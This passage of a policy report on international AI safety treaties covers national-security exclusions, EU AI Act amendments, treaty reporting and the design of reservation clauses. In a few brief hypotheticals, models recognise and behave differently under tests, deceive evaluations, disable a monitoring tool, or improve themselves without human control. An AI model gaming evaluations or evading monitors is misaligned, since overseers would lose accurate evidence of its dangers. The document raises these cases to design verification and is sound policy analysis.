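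Even a negotiated limit does not guarantee secrecy. The IAEA had been careful with a 266-page draft list of civilian nuclear sites, but in 2009 the US Government Printing Office accidentally posted it online. Officials said the list contained no classified information.

The exclusion's obvious weakness is that the United States alone decides when it applies. If it tells inspectors that a building has direct national security significance, they cannot go in to check. The other IAEA members accepted this from the United States, which had no obligation to allow inspections. They did not offer the same exclusion to countries without nuclear weapons, because any of those countries could have used it to hide a bomb programme.

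### Open limits, hidden limits and model evaluations

Other governments can read the exclusion in the Additional Protocol before deciding how much to rely on the inspections, and the United States complies with the agreement when it uses the exclusion. By contrast, Section 307 gives the United States power under domestic law to break a promise it made to them without qualification. The sample condition falls between the two because the United States disclosed it but did not negotiate it.

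A frontier-model treaty could follow either example. The European Parliament wants an AI agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, so the Additional Protocol is an obvious source for negotiators. They could exclude activities of direct national security significance and require managed access to anything else sensitive.

A model's most sensitive part is usually its weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The measures the Chemical Weapons Convention lists for protecting sensitive information during challenge inspections would work fairly well for AI inspections too.

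| Chemical inspection | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| The host removes secret papers and covers equipment | The host hides the model's military instructions and the files it can search |
| The host logs off its computers | Evaluators send questions to the model but cannot copy its weights |
| The laboratory reports only whether particular chemicals are present | Evaluators report only whether the model passed each agreed test |
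| Inspectors pick some buildings at random | Evaluators pick models at random from a numbered list |

The comparison with chemical inspections is weaker for test results. Some chemicals break down into known traces that are either present or absent, whereas a model's score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out a dangerous ability, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test. If the host allows only two days and a fixed set of questions, a pass is poor evidence that the model is safe. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on minimum conditions, such as how many attempts evaluators may make and whether they can use a version of the model without refusal training. They could also copy the rule that a host which withholds one form of access must offer another.

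Suppose our government ratified without any exclusion, and its parliament then passed a law that kept all test records in the country and let the prime minister refuse any evaluation. Foreign experts could no longer repeat the analysis and would have to trust a summary from the government whose model was in question. They also couldn't tell whether the prime minister had refused an evaluation to protect a military secret or to hide a dangerous model. Other parliaments might copy the law within a few years, particularly in countries whose developers dislike outside testing.

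A minister who had endorsed the September Call, with its request for evaluators' access, could hardly defend a general power to deny it.

Technical monitoring could reduce the need for visits. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches for projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips. These approaches include security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. The researchers warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack.

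A national-security exclusion would affect this kind of monitoring differently from how it would affect a visit. If a state can exempt a whole data centre, it can move a training run there, and the monitors elsewhere will record nothing unusual. An exclusion that covers particular uses is harder to exploit but harder to monitor, since the same chips can train both weapons systems and commercial models. As a compromise, each state could declare the total computing power it exempts, without giving locations. Others could then see whether the exempt share was 2 per cent or 40 per cent, although they would need some way to check the total.

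### The EU's commitment and the changing AI Act

A state can also change what it delivers by amending the law its declaration relies on. When the EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's main chapters to companies through its AI Act. The decision by the Council of the European Union is stricter, because under its Article 3 the EU will implement the convention "exclusively through" the Act and other relevant EU law.

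The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and adopted a regulation amending the Act on 8 July. Anyone following EU lawmaking could have expected the amendment, because two EU data-protection bodies had given their opinion on the proposal in January.

The most important change for the convention is the delay to the rules for high-risk systems. They would have applied to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, well before the convention could enter into force. If the convention received the last of its five required ratifications this month and took effect on 1 April 2027, it would bind the EU eight months before those rules applied, and sixteen months before the rules for AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

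The table shows what the Act would contribute on that date. Its pairing of provisions largely follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), which describes where the two texts overlap.

| Convention | AI Act | Position on 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing, Article 16 | Requirements for high-risk systems | Not yet applicable |
| Identifying AI-generated content, Article 8 | Machine-readable marking | Applicable, including to older systems since 2 December 2026 |
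| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, Article 15 | Transparency duties | Applicable since August 2026 |
| Assessing the need for bans, Article 16 | Prohibited practices | Applicable, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Digital literacy, Article 20 | Staff training | Applicable, but softer than before |

Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. This weaker training duty is probably still compatible with the convention, which only requires parties to encourage and promote digital skills.

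Other amendments give people more protection. The new bans cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office can appoint independent experts, impose daily penalties and order companies to give it access to their systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the amendments are more than a postponement. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

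The exemption for older systems could have effects that outlast the delay. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before its rules apply stays outside the Act unless its developer significantly changes the design. The developer can also keep selling new copies of the same type and model. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although frequent updates may bring many systems under them sooner.

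Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the Act's high-risk rules by 2 August 2030 in any case. But the convention gives states no choice about covering public authorities, and it has no grace period for systems already in use. A welfare office in an EU country could assess claims with an old system for more than three years after the convention took effect without following the Act's high-risk rules.

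The EU would not necessarily be in breach. The convention requires measures in proportion to the risk, and the Commission's memorandum also relies on data-protection and anti-discrimination law, which already apply to recruitment systems and welfare offices. Another party would have to show that these laws leave a particular duty unfulfilled, most plausibly one on risk management or testing.

Individual EU countries probably have little room to fill the gap, because the Act leaves few matters to national law. Companies can at least plan for the new dates, which are fixed regardless of when standards are ready, though the EU could change them again. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

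The EU did not have to amend its declaration, because the Act kept its name and number. A government in Norway or Japan that read the declaration in August 2026 would have found the same text as in May, although the Act had changed. The EU could alert other governments to such changes by sending a short note to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who must forward communications about the convention to the other parties and signatories. Any state that relies on a named law in its declaration would do well to promise such notes from the start.

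### Reporting under Article 24

Under Article 24 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The report must detail what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private actors. If the convention took effect on 1 April 2027, the EU's first report would be due by 1 April 2029, sixteen months before the deadline for older systems in public authorities.

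The Conference will decide the format of the reports. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention entering into force, so a government might have only a year left when it learns what to report. It should start collecting figures when it ratifies, because it cannot easily reconstruct how many systems its regulator examined two years earlier.

Article 24 does not expressly require a federal state to report on what its provinces have done, or any party to describe activities it excludes on national security grounds. But the Conference is also responsible for identifying the effects of reservations and declarations, so other parties can ask about the provinces at its meetings. The Conference can also make recommendations and hold public hearings, where campaign groups could compare a report with their own evidence.

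The Conference consists of government representatives and cannot fine anyone. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Article 26 requires an independent body within each country to oversee compliance. For the EU as a whole, the Commission has said it will monitor implementation itself. This may raise a question about independence, since the Commission also proposes AI laws and represents the EU at the Conference.

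### A model report entry

Suppose our government ratified the convention on 10 March 2027, became a party on 1 July 2027 and chose to take "other appropriate measures" for companies. It promised voluntary testing agreements and a complaints procedure. Its first report might deal with that choice as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Address the risks of AI systems that private actors develop or use, Article 3(1)(b) |
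| Declared limit | We take other appropriate measures instead of applying Chapters II to VI to private actors |
| Domestic basis | AI Safety Office Act, sections 4 to 9 |
| Measures in place | Five of the country's seven frontier developers have signed testing agreements |
| Measures still missing | Parliament has not yet passed the bill on complaints, which the government introduced in October 2028 |
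| Results up to 31 March 2029 | Developers released 14 frontier models. The Office tested 11 before release and asked for changes to 2. The other 3 came from the two developers without agreements |
| Legal changes since ratification | None that affects this obligation |
| Reason for keeping the limit | The government wants to see whether the remaining developers sign by the end of 2029 |
| Next review | Ministry of Digital Affairs, by 30 June 2030 |

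The entry shows that more than a fifth of the models went untested and that the voluntary system failed with developers who did not want to take part. This is uncomfortable for the government, but it gives the ministry a reason to ask parliament to make testing mandatory. The entry also shows that people still lack the promised complaints procedure. Other parties can ask about the bill by name.

An entry that read "the government continues to take appropriate measures" would give them no information and would be hard to reconcile with Article 24, which calls for details.

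A report on the defence reservation to the invented testing treaty would need more care, because the number of military models may be secret. The American chemical weapons statute has a useful arrangement, with a classified report for the legislature and an unclassified one for everyone else. The public version could confirm that the ministry's unit tested every exempt model before use, and disclose whether it stopped any from being used. A parliamentary committee would receive the numbers and the reasons in the classified version.

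### Signs that a limit is going wrong

Some problems are visible from outside the government, often before anyone has found a breach.

- **The review date passes in silence.** If the defence ministry has published nothing by January 2031, other parties should ask whether the promised review took place. A finding that the limit is still necessary is acceptable. The absence of any finding suggests that nobody looked.
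- **The substitute measure exists only on paper.** A testing unit needs a budget, staff and access to models. If the national budget has no money for it two years after ratification, the state has removed the original safeguard and put nothing in its place.
- **The exempt share grows.** An exception that covered 2 of 20 models at ratification and covers 12 of 30 five years later has become a different exception, even if nobody changed a word of it.
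- **A later statute is broader than the declaration.** Foreign ministries watch treaty notices more closely than other countries' security bills, so companies and campaign groups may notice this first.
- **Refusals come without alternatives.** A host that blocks one test to protect a secret can usually propose another. Repeated refusals with no counter-offer deserve an explanation at the highest level.
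- **Reports arrive late or hardly change.** The second American report under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights was due in 1998, and the government submitted it in 2005, together with the third.

None of these signs proves bad faith. A small ministry may miss a review because the responsible official left, and a rise in exempt models may reflect a real change in how an army works. Another government can first ask about the problem privately and offer help if the cause is a lack of staff. If the answers remain vague, it can raise the matter at the next meeting of the parties and, until then, stop relying on the other country's test results for the models concerned.

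## Weighing flexible commitments against binding ones

A treaty that lets states declare limits on their commitments may attract more members but require less of each one. Lawyers and political scientists have debated for decades whether this trade-off is worthwhile. They often misunderstand one another because "binding" and "strong" can refer to several qualities of an agreement, and an agreement may have some of these qualities without the others.

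### Legal force, precision, depth and participation

An agreement has legal force if a state that breaks it violates international law. It is precise if readers can tell exactly what it requires. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines an agreement's depth as how much it changes what states do from what they would have done without it. Participation usually means the number of member states, although for frontier AI their share of development matters more.

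| Agreement | Legal force | Precision | Depth | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Accord on bank capital, 1988 | None | High: capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets | Considerable for banks that had to raise capital | Twelve countries at first, later more than 100 |
| US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear warheads, 2002 | Binding | A ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, but no rules for counting them | Low, since both presidents had already announced the cuts | Two countries |
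| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Binding once in force | Low on testing ("where appropriate") | Small for the EU, larger for a country without an AI law | Two ratifications by the end of November 2026 |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | None | Mostly low | Small for developers that already allow outside tests | Six governments, according to the Canadian list |

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, which cites both the Basel Accord and the 2002 arms treaty, Raustiala (2005) treats an agreement as either binding or not, but its depth and monitoring as matters of degree. Negotiators can trade these qualities against each other. A government that insists on a binding text may have to give up inspections to get it, and the result can change less than a non-binding arrangement with regular reviews.

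An agreement's depth also differs between its parties. Raustiala expects powerful states to shape a treaty to suit themselves, leaving weaker states to make the larger changes. If the countries with the leading AI developers drafted a testing treaty, its rules might closely match what those developers already do, while a country with one young AI company would have to build a testing system from nothing.

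### The case for flexible commitments

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared "hard" and "soft" international law in 2000. Hard law, in their sense, consists of precise, legally binding obligations that a court or other third party interprets. It makes governments' promises more credible, partly because breaking a promise damages a government's reputation for keeping its word. Soft law weakens one or more of these features. It is easier to agree on, requires states to give up less sovereignty and helps governments with different interests compromise.

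Soft law also lets governments act before they understand a problem well, which is a considerable advantage in AI. A treaty that prescribed one set of tests could lose its value if models learned to recognise the tests, and amending it might take years.

Helfer (2006), in *Not Fully Committed?*, discusses reservations as one way treaty designers deal with risk. Others include a limited duration, an amendment procedure and a right to withdraw. A reservation is more selective than withdrawal, which ends every obligation at once. But a state normally has to make its reservation when it joins, which is when it knows least about how the treaty will work.

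Edward Swaine pointed out that the other parties to a treaty learn from a state's reservations which duties it does not intend to perform. They also learn something when a state could have made a reservation and chose not to. If a treaty bans reservations, the other parties lose this information, and a reluctant government may ratify the whole text and ignore the parts it dislikes.

### Why high compliance may mean little

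States comply with most of their treaties most of the time, and they rarely face punishment when they don't. Scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishment has little to do with compliance. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency.

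Downs and colleagues answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either, so she concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. She overlooks that an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music. Similarly, governments tend to choose treaties they can easily comply with, so a high compliance rate may only show that the treaties demand little.

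They illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts bring both countries larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. Even if a single breach ended cooperation forever, the two could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

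The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Complying with it was easy because it largely matched what both sides had planned. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was far more ambitious, and governments broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced.

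Reservations make compliance rates even less informative. Suppose ten states each accept five duties under a strict treaty and perform 45 of the 50. Under a flexible treaty, they reserve against the ten hardest duties and perform the remaining 40. Their compliance rate is then 100 per cent instead of 90, even though they perform five fewer duties.

The argument has weak points. Downs and colleagues conceded that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, though they suspected the collapse of the Soviet system explained this. They also dismissed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as shallow, because most of the early cuts came before it was ratified. The parties later tightened the protocol until it phased out nearly all of those chemicals, so a treaty's depth at signature can be a poor guide to what it eventually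 achieves.

Trade fits the theory better. When governments agreed on deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A losing country could previously block a ruling, but under the new World Trade Organization only a unanimous decision could reject one. Enforcement weakened in December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

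### Who makes reservations

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2007) tested two accounts of why states make reservations, using six core human rights treaties and counting reservations together with understandings and declarations. Liberal democracies should make more reservations if governments that take treaties seriously use them to make honest promises, and fewer if reservations are mainly a way to escape human rights duties. Liberal democracies had made more of these statements than other countries.

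This result supports the more charitable explanation, but counting statements doesn't measure how much of a treaty each one excludes. Malaysia's single statement about sharia and its constitution potentially affected the whole women's rights convention, while a democracy might file five statements that only concern details of juvenile detention.

*Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky 2020) examines reservations to individual paragraphs of ten human rights treaties. It finds more reservations to demanding provisions, meaning those that are strong and precise and require action at home, such as the ban on returning people to a country where they would risk torture. Governments thus appear to weigh each obligation separately, whatever their type of regime.

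Reservations to individual treaty provisions are rare. In an enlarged version of the dataset, which pairs each country with a treaty provision, only 1,013 of 77,821 observations, or about 1.3 per cent, are reservations. This figure excludes reservations to a treaty as a whole, which can be the most damaging.

Governments are also more likely to make reservations when national law falls short of the treaty and independent domestic judges would probably enforce the treaty. McKibben and Western, in *'Reserved Ratification'*, similarly argue that presidents and prime ministers use reservations to prevent challenges to their policies at home. This complicates Neumayer's finding, since a democracy may make a reservation precisely because its promise would otherwise have an effect.

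Across ten human rights treaties, states were less likely to ratify those with more demanding obligations, even though they could have joined with reservations. Negotiators of an AI treaty therefore shouldn't assume that a generous reservation clause will bring in every reluctant government.

States attach reservations to human rights treaties unusually often. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of the human rights agreements, 32 per cent had reservations when they entered into force, compared with 1 per cent of the economic ones. Almost 40 per cent of the human rights agreements used vague language, compared with 2 per cent of the economic agreements.

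Economic agreements can be flexible. The typical agreement in the sample has a limited duration, so governments can renegotiate when it ends. About half the agreements provide for settling disputes, and human rights agreements are roughly twice as likely as environmental ones to do so. States can therefore combine flexibility on one point with a firm procedure on another.

### The effect of the default

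A treaty with an optional duty can bind only the states that opt in, or it can bind every state that does not opt out, as the health regulations do. A purely calculating government should make the same choice under either rule, since a short declaration is all it needs to get the result it prefers.

Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, found that in practice governments respond differently to opt-in and opt-out clauses. The clearest evidence comes from clauses that send disputes to the International Court of Justice. According to Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, only a small percentage of states accepted the Court's jurisdiction when they had to opt in, but 80 per cent kept it when they could opt out. The UN climate convention requires states to opt in, and when Hyvarinen was writing, only the Netherlands had done so.

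Treaties with opt-out clauses may have attracted governments that were already comfortable with the Court, which could account for part of the gap. Galbraith considered other such explanations and still concluded that the framing matters a great deal. Officials may favour whatever the treaty presents as normal, and a busy ministry can also indefinitely postpone the work of opting in.

Separate agreements attract more states than opt-in clauses do. In most cases, states joined the optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they used opt-in clauses in the treaties themselves. A protocol has its own signing ceremony and list of parties, so campaigners and parliaments can more easily ask why a country is missing from it.

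For an AI testing treaty, this suggests making outside tests the default and requiring a state to file a reservation if it wants an exemption. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea assigns arbitration by default to countries that don't choose a court or tribunal for their disputes. By 2016, only 44 of the 164 countries that had ratified it had made a choice. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no such default.

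### How far the evidence applies to AI

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of 224 studies of treaties. They found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance as the exceptions. In other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. This favours Downs and colleagues over those who rely on transparency and assistance alone. However, few treaties in those fields have strong enforcement, and the states that accept it may already have intended to comply.

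None of the studies dealt with AI safety. Human rights treaties differ from AI safety standards because a state's duties under them are owed mainly to people under its own authority. If Norway reserves the right to detain some young offenders with adults, people in Japan are no less safe. But an untested AI model in one country can harm people in many others, and exempting its developer may pressure competitors to skip tests too.

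The average behaviour of some 190 governments is also a poor guide to what the United States or China would do, and their choices would matter most. The finding about demanding provisions applies more easily to AI standards, because it concerns how governments read a text. Governments will probably accept a duty to report incidents more readily than a duty to admit outside testers, and the countries with independent courts may be the most careful about what they sign.

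Trade agreements succeed partly because members can withhold benefits, and mutual recognition of test certificates would give members of an AI treaty a similar benefit to withhold. A ban on dangerous training runs would be more like arms control, where the important states are few and secrecy is common. The tariff model of Downs and colleagues also assumes that each side can tell when the other has cheated, which suits public customs tariffs better than training runs hidden inside guarded data centres.

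### Ten states and two clauses

A treaty's membership figures can mislead, as an invented example shows. Ten states together hold all the world's frontier computing power. Negotiators can offer them a strict treaty, with no reservations, or a flexible one. Both contain a duty to report serious incidents and a duty to have outsiders test models.

Six of the ten states would join the strict treaty. Together they hold 55 per cent of the computing power, including one large state with 30 per cent. All ten would join the flexible treaty, but that large state and another with 30 per cent would enter reservations to the testing clause.

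| | Strict treaty | Flexible treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 6 | 10 |
| Computing power covered by incident reporting | 55% | 100% |
| Computing power covered by outside testing | 55% | 40% |

Testing coverage falls even though four more states join the flexible treaty. Three small states that accept the testing clause add 15 per cent, but a large state that would have accepted testing under a binding treaty opts out, which removes 30 per cent. Newcomers increase a clause's coverage only if those that accept it hold more computing power than the existing members that opt out of it.

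A government that mainly wants early warning of accidents should choose a treaty that allows reservations, while a government worried about untested models would have reason to prefer one that bans them. Negotiators can avoid this choice by allowing reservations to some clauses and banning them for others.

The size of an exemption matters as well. If the two large states exempted only classified defence models, and those used a tenth of their computing power, outside testing would cover 94 per cent of the total. Substitute measures could also change the result. Suppose the two states exempted everything but ran their own tests, which caught half as many faults as outside tests. Counting those tests at half value would bring effective coverage to 70 per cent. The flexible treaty would provide more effective coverage than the strict one as long as the states' own tests caught more than a quarter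 as many faults as outside tests.

These calculations depend on guesses about which states would join. Governments have an incentive to exaggerate their reluctance during negotiations. A large state that would accept a strict treaty, for example, may hide this until it has secured an exemption.

### Which AI rules can tolerate exceptions

The number of states a safety rule covers is a good measure of some rules' value but a poor measure of others'. Accident reports from five states are still useful if a sixth state does not report. Under other rules, a single exempt state could undo the benefit for everyone else, so negotiators need to know which kind each rule is.

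| Rule | Can one exempt state undo the benefit? | Exceptions a treaty could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | Omission of secret details, or a longer deadline |
| Evaluation methods | No, though its results are harder to compare | Notified differences |
| Outside testing | In part | Narrow exemptions with a substitute test |
| Security of model weights | Often, if it holds copies of the same models or has equally capable ones | Different methods that protect the weights equally well |
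| Capability limits | Usually, if it is able to exceed them | None for states with that ability |

Incident reporting becomes more useful with each state that joins. If a developer discovers that its model can disable a common monitoring tool, its report lets developers elsewhere check their own models. A state that reports nothing deprives the others of information about its own incidents, but it does not make that warning less useful. It may also receive warnings without contributing any. The parties could reserve detailed reports for states that supply their own, while still sending urgent warnings to everyone.

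A state exempt from the common **evaluation methods** bears most of the burden itself, because its developers may have to repeat their tests abroad, as a carmaker does when its home country applies different vehicle rules. A different method can be useful if it finds faults that the common one misses. Harm is more likely when a state uses an easier test and presents the result as equivalent, so it should have to declare the difference.

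**Outside testing** is harder to classify. Each test can find faults in one model, so testing 40 per cent of models is better than testing none. But an exempt developer can sell an untested model abroad or release its weights for anyone to download, and may do so months before a tested competitor reaches the market. Other states can limit such sales by requiring tests before a model is sold in their territory, but they have no similar control over weights that anyone can download.

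The security of model weights often depends on the least protected copy. Suppose a company keeps the same model in five data centres, each with a 2 per cent chance of theft each year. If the risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one theft is just under 10 per cent. If one of the five is in an exempt country and its risk is 20 per cent, the total rises to about 26 per cent. A treaty could let a state exempt its own data centres from the common security rules and still protect the other parties' models, if developers kept those models out of the exempt centres. This would not help if the exempt state had an equally dangerous model of its own that could be stolen.

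**Capability limits** leave the least room for exemptions. A treaty might forbid training models that can design a new pandemic virus or improve themselves without human control. If one state with enough chips is exempt, it can still build such a model, and the others may abandon the limit for fear of falling behind. Exempting a country with no advanced data centres would do little harm at first, but it could attract developers seeking to avoid the rule.

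A limit that doesn't cover every project can still reduce the danger. If ten projects each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the combined chance is nearly 10 per cent. If nine of them stop, it falls to 1 per cent. The benefit may be smaller if the team running the tenth speeds up because it sees an opportunity, or if that project's success would make a disaster almost certain even with the others stopped.

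### Proposals for strict treaties

The European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, The Brussels Times reported. The resolution deals mainly with AI in EU institutions and democratic life. It is not binding and also calls for safeguards that do not hold back innovation, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*.

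Ministers have since taken up the idea of a global agreement. On 1 December 2026, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should take a common position and initiate such an agreement, as UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported, citing Politico. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models.

The case for strict rules is strongest where one exemption can undo everyone's efforts. Advocates can also argue that governments learn from experience only if they survive their mistakes, which is a reason to be less patient with flexible commitments on AI than on tariffs. It also helps their case that few countries can train frontier models. A treaty that needed 150 ratifications would probably require generous exceptions, but an effective limit on capabilities might at first need only a handful of states.

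Strictness can also stop governments from copying each other's exemptions, as critics of the American limits on chemical inspections feared they would.

Nuclear non-proliferation is an awkward model, however, because its main treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids other members to acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty built the same way would restrict countries that are behind and leave the leaders, including the United States and China, largely free, even though the leaders' models most need outside tests.

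An AI treaty could use a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons accepted inspections and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Governments could offer chips or access to advanced models in return for inspections and secure data centres. Chips would be easier to track than models, because a factory has to make each one, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights in hours or days.

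### The case for national discretion

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in September 2026 that the US government does not want international regulation because it fears that it would hamper innovation. She countered that well-designed rules can help innovation by giving people confidence in the technology, and said the EU would keep seeking an agreement on AI safety and security, the Armenian news site Mitk.am reported.

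Governments have good reasons to want some discretion. Nobody yet knows which evaluations best predict dangerous behaviour, and countries that try different methods can learn from each other. A common rule can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts it. If they all relied on a single test and a model learned to deceive it, none of them would detect the danger.

A framework treaty is one way to combine discretion with a lasting commitment. It sets general aims, regular meetings and reporting duties, and leaves stricter rules to later agreements. Its weakness is that those stricter rules can take years to arrive. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for developed countries, in 1997. Kyoto did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Such a timetable would be hard to defend for AI, which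 changes within months.

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change also shows that a treaty can ban all reservations and still leave much to its parties' discretion. Each country sets its own target for reducing emissions, and has a legal duty to prepare and report its plans but not to achieve the reductions in them. Negotiators who want an AI treaty "without exceptions" could similarly end up with one that requires every state to publish a safety plan but lets each state decide what to put in it.

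More flexibility does not always bring in the states that matter. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the more than 80 participating countries endorsed it, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which cites Reuters. Officials described a dilemma, since a country that limited itself might fall behind less restrained rivals. Making a declaration non-binding does not solve this problem, because a state may need evidence that its rivals are restraining themselves, and a declaration without monitoring cannot provide it.

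*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties with overwhelming support have often proved fragile, while those that emerged from intense disagreement have tended to last. This may be because hard negotiations force governments to find and settle their differences before they sign. If states all accept a duty to test AI systems because "where appropriate" is vague enough for each to interpret in its own way, they may only start to argue about what the duty requires after ratification.

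### Designs between the two

Negotiators can let states limit their commitments while restricting which limits are allowed and how long they last. The Council of Europe's Criminal Law Convention on Corruption, opened for signature in 1999, lists the provisions that states may reserve against and lets each state choose at most five. A reservation lasts three years and is renewable, but it lapses if the state fails to confirm it after a reminder and a six-month extension. The state must also explain to the convention's monitoring body why it still needs the reservation.

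#### A closed list of reservations

A closed list of permitted reservations protects the clauses that must apply without exception. An AI treaty could permit reservations on the format of incident reports and the testing of classified models, and forbid them on capability limits. Each state would know before joining what the others might exclude, and states would not need to argue over whether a listed reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

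An important state will stay out if the list of permitted exceptions omits a constitutional problem that the state cannot solve. But if negotiators add an item for every delegation, the list may authorise exceptions that would have failed the object-and-purpose test, as an entry reading only "national security" would.

#### Expiry dates

A state must act to keep a reservation that expires; if it does nothing, the full obligation applies. This relies on the power of defaults that Galbraith describes. Because the treaty itself provides for renewal, an extension would not count as a late reservation.

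Regular scrutiny appears to encourage states to withdraw their reservations. In nine human rights treaties between 1966 and 2014, states were about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw a reservation in a year when a treaty body was reviewing them. Each additional objection from another state was associated with an increase of roughly one percentage point, though the effect levelled off. Some governments may have already planned to withdraw a reservation and timed the announcement for the review, so the review may explain only part of the 12-point difference.

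Expiry dates suit limitations declared because of a shortage of staff or laboratories better than those declared because of a constitution. Making a federation renew the same statement every three years would waste officials' time unless its constitution was likely to change. Renewals can also become routine, so the treaty should require new reasons and figures each time.

#### Required substitute measures

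A treaty can make an exemption conditional on another safeguard. A state that keeps outsiders away from classified models might have to have a separate government laboratory test them, store the results and let a parliamentary committee see the records. This keeps some protection in place and makes the exemption less attractive to a state that only wants to save money.

The treaty has to define the substitute test precisely enough to rule out a token effort, for instance by requiring that testers be independent and have a minimum amount of time with each model. Other parties still cannot check how well a secret test was done. If a model's failure could threaten other countries, they may reasonably ask for some form of managed access as well.

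#### Protocols that tighten later

The Montreal Protocol shows how a modest start can lead to strict rules. In 1987 it required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund helped them with the costs. The protocol banned reservations and restricted trade in the chemicals it covered with non-members.

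The Montreal Protocol's procedure for making rules stricter matters as much as its phase-out dates. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision applies to every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties update its tests by vote but require ratification for a new capability limit.

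If a protocol is voluntary, states that would have accepted its terms as part of a stricter treaty may skip it. In the ten-state example, suppose everyone joins a basic agreement on incident reporting, and a separate protocol covers testing. The large state that would have joined the strict treaty might have wanted mainly the incident reports, which it can now get from the basic agreement without joining the protocol. The protocol needs benefits of its own, such as mutual recognition of test certificates, to attract that state.

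States may also hesitate to accept a costly protocol before their competitors do. A threshold for entry into force can reassure them. Kyoto needed 55 parties, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI protocol could wait until its members held, say, 70 per cent of frontier computing power. But a high threshold gives large states that have not yet joined great bargaining power. After the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia.

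#### A combined clause

The invented testing treaty from the earlier examples could combine three of these designs in its reservation clause:

> 1. On joining, a state may reserve the right not to apply Article 5 to models that it uses solely for classified defence purposes. It may make no other reservation to this treaty.
> 2. Before the state first uses an exempt model, a body that took no part in developing the model shall test it and may forbid its use.
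> 3. The reservation lapses after five years unless the state renews it and tells the other parties why it still needs the reservation. A renewal may not widen the reservation.

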